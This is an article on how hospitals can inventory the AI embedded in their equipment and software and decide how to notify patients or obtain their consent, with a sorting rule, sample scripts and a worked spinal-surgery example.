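Many hospitals have yet to inventory their AI tools. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, an online guide, cites a 2025 survey of US health systems by CHIME, an association of health IT executives, and Censinet, a company that sells software for managing AI risk. In the survey, 84% of health systems had some kind of AI steering committee, but only 10% had an automated inventory of the AI tools running in their clinics. Some of the other 90% may keep a list by hand, but such a list goes out of date whenever a manufacturer updates a scanner and nobody tells the person who keeps the list.

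York and Scarborough Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust, in northern England, publishes a fairly detailed register of 14 products, four of which analyse medical images. The register gives each product's purpose, the personal data it uses, its possible harms and whether a person checks its output. A patient with a suspected stroke could learn from it that software called Rapid AI looks for bleeding on the scan and that a clinician reviews the result.

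The York register also covers software that routes phone calls, analyses CCTV footage and checks job applicants' visas, but it has no entry for AI that forms images inside a scanner. The trust's scanners may not contain any. But every entry has the reference number of a data-protection assessment, and a register built from such assessments could easily miss embedded AI, because the scanner handled the same personal data before the AI was added. The register also doesn't show software versions or which hospital uses each product, and one of its 14 entries is for a product the trust has decided not to pursue.

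The Dutch hospital UMC Utrecht's *AI Applications in use* describes only three uses: a model that predicts missed appointments so that staff can phone patients to remind them, and two tools that draft discharge letters and summarise patients' histories. It does not tell patients whether the hospital's scanners use AI.

KHI's template includes a blank register for hospitals to fill in. The table compares it with what a hospital would need in order to tell a particular patient about a particular machine. The entries are invented.

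| Field | Example | In KHI's register? |
|---|---|---|
| Product and manufacturer | CT scanner, with model name | Yes |
| What the AI does | Reduces noise in images | Yes |
| Known limits | Less reliable near metal implants | Only whether someone has documented them |
| Person responsible | Lead CT radiographer | Yes |
| Software version | 4.2, installed 3 March | No |
| Location | CT room 2 | No |
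| Procedures | All CT scans in room 2 | No |
| Can staff switch it off? | Yes, at the console | No |

KHI designed its register mainly to control which tools staff may use, so it has columns for security and privacy agreements. Under the template, staff may not use any AI tool that is missing from the register. Taken literally, this rule would bar staff from using a CT scanner after an update added AI to it, until someone entered the AI in the register.

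Equipment engineers are probably the best people to keep the inventory, because they already have a register of every machine and could add the missing columns. A hospital administrator in the Houston focus groups described a similar approach of making "our existing governance AI smart" instead of creating new governance (*Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*). The booking system usually records which room a patient is due in, so it could add the right sentence to the appointment letter. After the scan, staff could check the image file, which normally records the scanner's model and software version.

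### Sorting the uses

The hospital then has to decide what to tell patients about each entry, and the best-known American guidance leaves this almost entirely to its judgment. In September 2025, CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It advises hospitals to notify patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and to obtain consent "where and when relevant". Mount Sinai's *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025) similarly asks staff to inform patients "to the extent possible". A radiology manager couldn't tell from any of these phrases whether to mention noise-reduction software.

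The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on the guidance in June 2026. Assessors check, among other things, whether a hospital supports transparency, consent and education for patients, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). They don't assess individual AI products.

Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), New Jersey's largest health network, announced in July that it was the first network to earn the certificate. The network tells patients that they can ask their care team how AI may support their care, and it trains staff to answer. This helps patients who already suspect that AI is involved. The announcement gives no figures on how many patients ask or what they learn. The network labeled the summary at the top of the announcement "AI generated", but labeling text is much easier than labeling a scan.

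Susannah Rose of Vanderbilt University and Devora Shapiro of Ohio University proposed a more definite rule in the journal *CHEST* in 2024. Ohio University's *Heritage College of Osteopathic Medicine researcher tackles ethics of AI* (2024) lists their five criteria: how independently the AI makes decisions, how far it departs from established practice, whether it interacts with patients, how much risk it adds, and how hard it would be to notify patients or obtain consent. The hospital scores each tool on these criteria to decide whether it requires patient consent, notification or neither. According to *Artificial intelligence in trauma care*, a review that applies the rule to emergencies, autonomous systems that significantly change clinical standards need full consent, while notification is enough for tools that support a clinician.

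The fifth criterion is a weakness because a hospital with no inventory would find it very hard to notify patients, and so might conclude that it owed them less. It would be better to consider difficulty only when choosing how to tell patients, for example by letter instead of in a conversation.

A hospital could combine the other criteria with the attention to physical harm in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* to produce a short set of questions. The first "yes" would settle the matter:

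1. Does the law require permission, as it often does for recording a conversation? Ask for consent.
2. Could an error seriously injure the patient, because the AI guides instruments, sets treatment or makes decisions that no clinician reviews? Ask for consent if there is a reasonable alternative, and otherwise give individual notice.
3. Does the AI affect what a clinician concludes about the patient, or how soon she looks? Give individual notice.
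4. Does the AI play some other part in the patient's care? A general notice is enough.

Anything else, such as software that forecasts how many gloves to order, needs no notice. A general notice has the same wording for everyone, while an individual notice, given on paper or in conversation, describes the AI in the patient's own procedure. This rule is consistent with the view in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* that not every background algorithm needs a separate signed form.

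A committee would answer the questions once for each entry in the inventory and again after a major update, so clinicians wouldn't have to decide for every patient. The committee could easily err by relying on the manufacturer's account of how people use the product. If the manual states that a clinician reviews every result but the night staff rarely do, the tool may belong under question 2.

### What the clinician says

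Clinicians can find advice on what to say, but much of it assumes they have plenty of time. *Artificial Intelligence and Informed Consent*, written by Cascella for the malpractice insurer MedPro, recommends explaining how the AI works, its accuracy, its risks and benefits, the alternatives, the clinician's own experience with it, which tasks people do and which the machine does, the safeguards, and the privacy risks. A surgeon could cover all this for one important system, but a radiographer couldn't do so for every scan and may have no accuracy figure to give.

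*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a layered script that would take about 60 to 90 seconds. The clinician begins with one sentence: "An AI system will assist your clinician; a human remains responsible for your care." A 30-second "AI Fact Label" then explains in plain language the system's purpose, its main limits and any patient groups for whom it works less well. Patients who want more detail can follow a link or scan a code.

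The clinician then asks the patient to explain in their own words what the AI adds and what its limits are, a technique called teach-back. The clinician also offers a review by a human alone, with no penalty for choosing it, and records the patient's choice and the model's version.

The opening sentence takes roughly 6 seconds to say at an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute. Adding the 30-second label leaves 24 to 54 seconds for the teach-back and the offer of a human review. A patient with a question would probably use up the rest of the time.

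A radiographer who scans 40 patients a day would spend an hour on the script at 90 seconds per patient, or 40 minutes at 60 seconds. If each appointment lasts 15 minutes, an hour equals four scans, although staff could have some of the conversations in the waiting area while the scanner is busy. If only four of the 40 patients needed the full 90-second script, it would take six minutes a day.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the script works. Li and colleagues present no patient data, but suggest that hospitals aim for at least 80% comprehension and a median trust rating of 4 out of 5. The comprehension target is sensible, but hospitals could be tempted to meet the trust target by making their notices more reassuring than the evidence justifies.

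A general notice takes far less work than telling each patient individually, because it needs no staff time per patient once it is written. Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and your health care* tells the public, "We may use AI to support healthcare professionals". But such a page may inform nobody, because patients have to find it and then guess whether it applies to them. Hospitals could easily count how many people open the page, and could ask a sample of patients after their scans whether they knew about the AI, but published results of this kind are hard to find.

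A printed sentence about AI use in the patient's own scan is a reasonable compromise for most imaging. It takes a few seconds to read and requires no staff time unless the patient asks. Some of the Danish colonoscopy patients didn't remember what staff had told them at the bedside about AI, so putting the sentence in the appointment letter as well as on the form would help.

Disclosure is even simpler for written messages, because the message can include the notice. One health system decided to tell patients whenever a clinician had used an AI draft and has kept this as standard practice, according to *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* in Becker's Hospital Review.

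### A CT scan and a spinal operation

Suppose a man needs surgery because a vertebra in his lower back has slipped forward and is pressing on a nerve. His surgeon will use metal screws to join that vertebra to the next one. She will plan where the screws go from a CT scan taken beforehand, then follow the plan on a navigation system during the operation.

The hospital's inventory shows six uses of AI in his care:

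| AI component | What it does | Result of the sorting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe | Records the clinic visit and drafts the surgeon's notes | Consent |
| Positioning camera | Helps line him up in the CT scanner | General notice |
| Noise reduction | Makes the CT images clearer | General notice |
| Fracture software | Checks the scan and may move it up the radiologist's queue | Individual notice |
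| Screw planning | Outlines the vertebrae and proposes a path for each screw | Consent |
| Staffing model | Predicts how many nurses the ward will need | No notice |

The surgeon asks about the scribe at the start of the clinic visit: "May I use AI software to record our conversation and draft my notes? I'll check them, and if you'd rather not, I'll type them myself."

The general notice is on the hospital's website and in every appointment letter: "Some of our equipment uses artificial intelligence (AI), for example to position you in a scanner or make images clearer. Our website has a full list, or you can ask us for a copy."

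The CT form includes a short statement about the patient's scan: "AI software will check your scan for broken bones and may flag it for a radiologist to read sooner. The software can miss things, and a radiologist will read your whole scan either way."

The screw-planning software needs a conversation, because a badly placed screw can injure a nerve and the surgeon can plan the paths without AI. She discusses it in clinic, along with the other risks of the operation. She starts with one sentence: "I'd like to use AI software to plan where the screws go in your spine." Then she gives the equivalent of the fact label:

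"The software outlines the bones on your scan and suggests a path for each screw. I check every path and can change it. The manufacturer says the software is less accurate in patients with old metal implants, which you don't have. A badly placed screw can injure a nerve, with or without the software. I can also plan the paths myself. Which would you prefer?"

Together these come to 79 words and take about half a minute to say. She asks him to describe what the software will do, answers his questions, and gives him a leaflet with the product's name, version and test results. On the consent form, she writes "with AI-assisted planning of screw positions" after the name of the operation, and "planning by the surgeon alone" among the alternatives.

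The surgeon also has to record what happened. KHI's template includes a sample statement for the medical record that says the doctor made the decision "independently" and that the AI output was "one input among several considered". But a surgeon could paste this in even if she had accepted the software's plan without much thought. A more informative entry would be "Patient agreed to AI planning, version 3.1. Four paths proposed, one changed."

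Notifying this patient takes perhaps three minutes of staff time over several weeks, mostly for the screw planning. The hospital would have done much more work beforehand. If its inventory had described the navigation system only as "surgical navigation", neither the form nor the surgeon would have mentioned AI.

### Refusal, and AI that staff cannot switch off

KHI's sample wording lets patients refuse an AI scribe, and KHI advises rural hospitals to make clear that refusing won't delay or reduce patients' care. That is true of note-taking, because the doctor can type the notes, but it may not be true of equipment. If staff switch off a CT scanner's AI noise reduction, they may have to use more radiation to get an equally clear image, and a patient who refuses should be told this too.

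The fracture software is easier to do without, since the radiologist can read the man's scan in its normal place in the queue. But the man would have to object before the scan, because the software may analyse the images within minutes. The radiographer therefore needs a way to exclude one patient's scan from the software, and the hospital should test that method before promising patients a choice.

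If staff can't switch the AI off, the hospital should say so in the notice: "This scanner always uses AI to form its images. We can book you on a different scanner, but you would wait about two weeks." A hospital with no other scanner can offer to refer the patient elsewhere. If the patient still refuses the scan, the doctor should explain what could happen without it, as with any other refusal, and shouldn't withhold other care.

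Some clinics use AI because they have no specialist to do the work. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania, where radiologists are scarce. It can run in remote places with no internet connection and no trained reader on site. Patients aren't told that software has analysed their X-ray and have no formal way to ask a person to check it. Brown and Yamoah want a human override to be compulsory, but a clinic with no radiologist can't provide one on site. It could still tell patients that software reads their X-rays, offer a sputum test to those who object, and send disputed X-rays to a reader in a larger town when it next has a connection.

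### Emergencies and last-minute changes

When a patient arrives unconscious, staff can't explain the software and shouldn't wait for consent. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* cites the view that AI should come under the existing legal exceptions for emergency treatment. Li and colleagues suggest "deferred consent", which staff document and complete as soon as they can. The term is a little misleading because patients can't refuse a scan that has already happened. In practice, the hospital would notify them afterwards, and a sentence in the discharge letter would usually be enough. If a later decision depended on the AI's output, the doctor should tell the patient beforehand.

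Equipment can also change at short notice. Suppose the navigation system breaks down on the morning of the man's operation, and the only spare has no AI. The surgeon can plan the screw placement herself. She has already discussed this alternative with him, so she only needs to tell him about the change.

It would be harder if he had refused AI planning and the only working system relied on it. His surgeon would then have to use another method that she could perform safely, or postpone the operation. The consent form could cover this in advance: "We may need to use a different navigation system on the day. We will not use AI to plan your screws unless you have agreed."

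Somebody has to notice a change of equipment while the patient is still awake. Many operating teams already confirm the patient's identity, procedure and consent before the anaesthetic. They could also check then that the equipment in the room matches the consent form. This would take a few seconds, but it works only if the inventory, or a label on the machine, shows which systems use AI.

### Implants that change after consent

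A patient with an implanted heart monitor keeps the same device while its software changes. *Hype vs Reality in the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Workflows* warns that explanations of AI can become invalid as continuously learning systems evolve. They can also become invalid when a company releases a new version of a model that doesn't learn by itself.

Before implanting the monitor, the clinic should tell the patient, "AI software on the company's computers removes some alerts before we see them. It can remove a real alert by mistake, so call us if you faint, even if you haven't heard from us. The company may change the software, and we'll contact you if a change affects what you should do."

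Asking for new consent at every update would be impractical, and a patient who received monthly letters would probably stop opening them. A web page with dated versions would be enough for routine changes. The clinic should contact her directly if the software starts doing something new, if it becomes less reliable for patients like her, or if she needs to respond differently to symptoms. The manufacturer would have to tell the clinic before the change, and the clinic would need an up-to-date list of who has which device.

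A patient with an implanted monitor may not be able to refuse an update to its algorithms. They run on the manufacturer's network, so the clinic may be unable to keep one patient on the old version. If the product allows it, the clinic could ask the manufacturer to turn off the false-alert filter for her and accept more false alerts. Otherwise she may have to choose between accepting the new software and having the monitor removed, so she needs to know before it is implanted whether the filter can be turned off.
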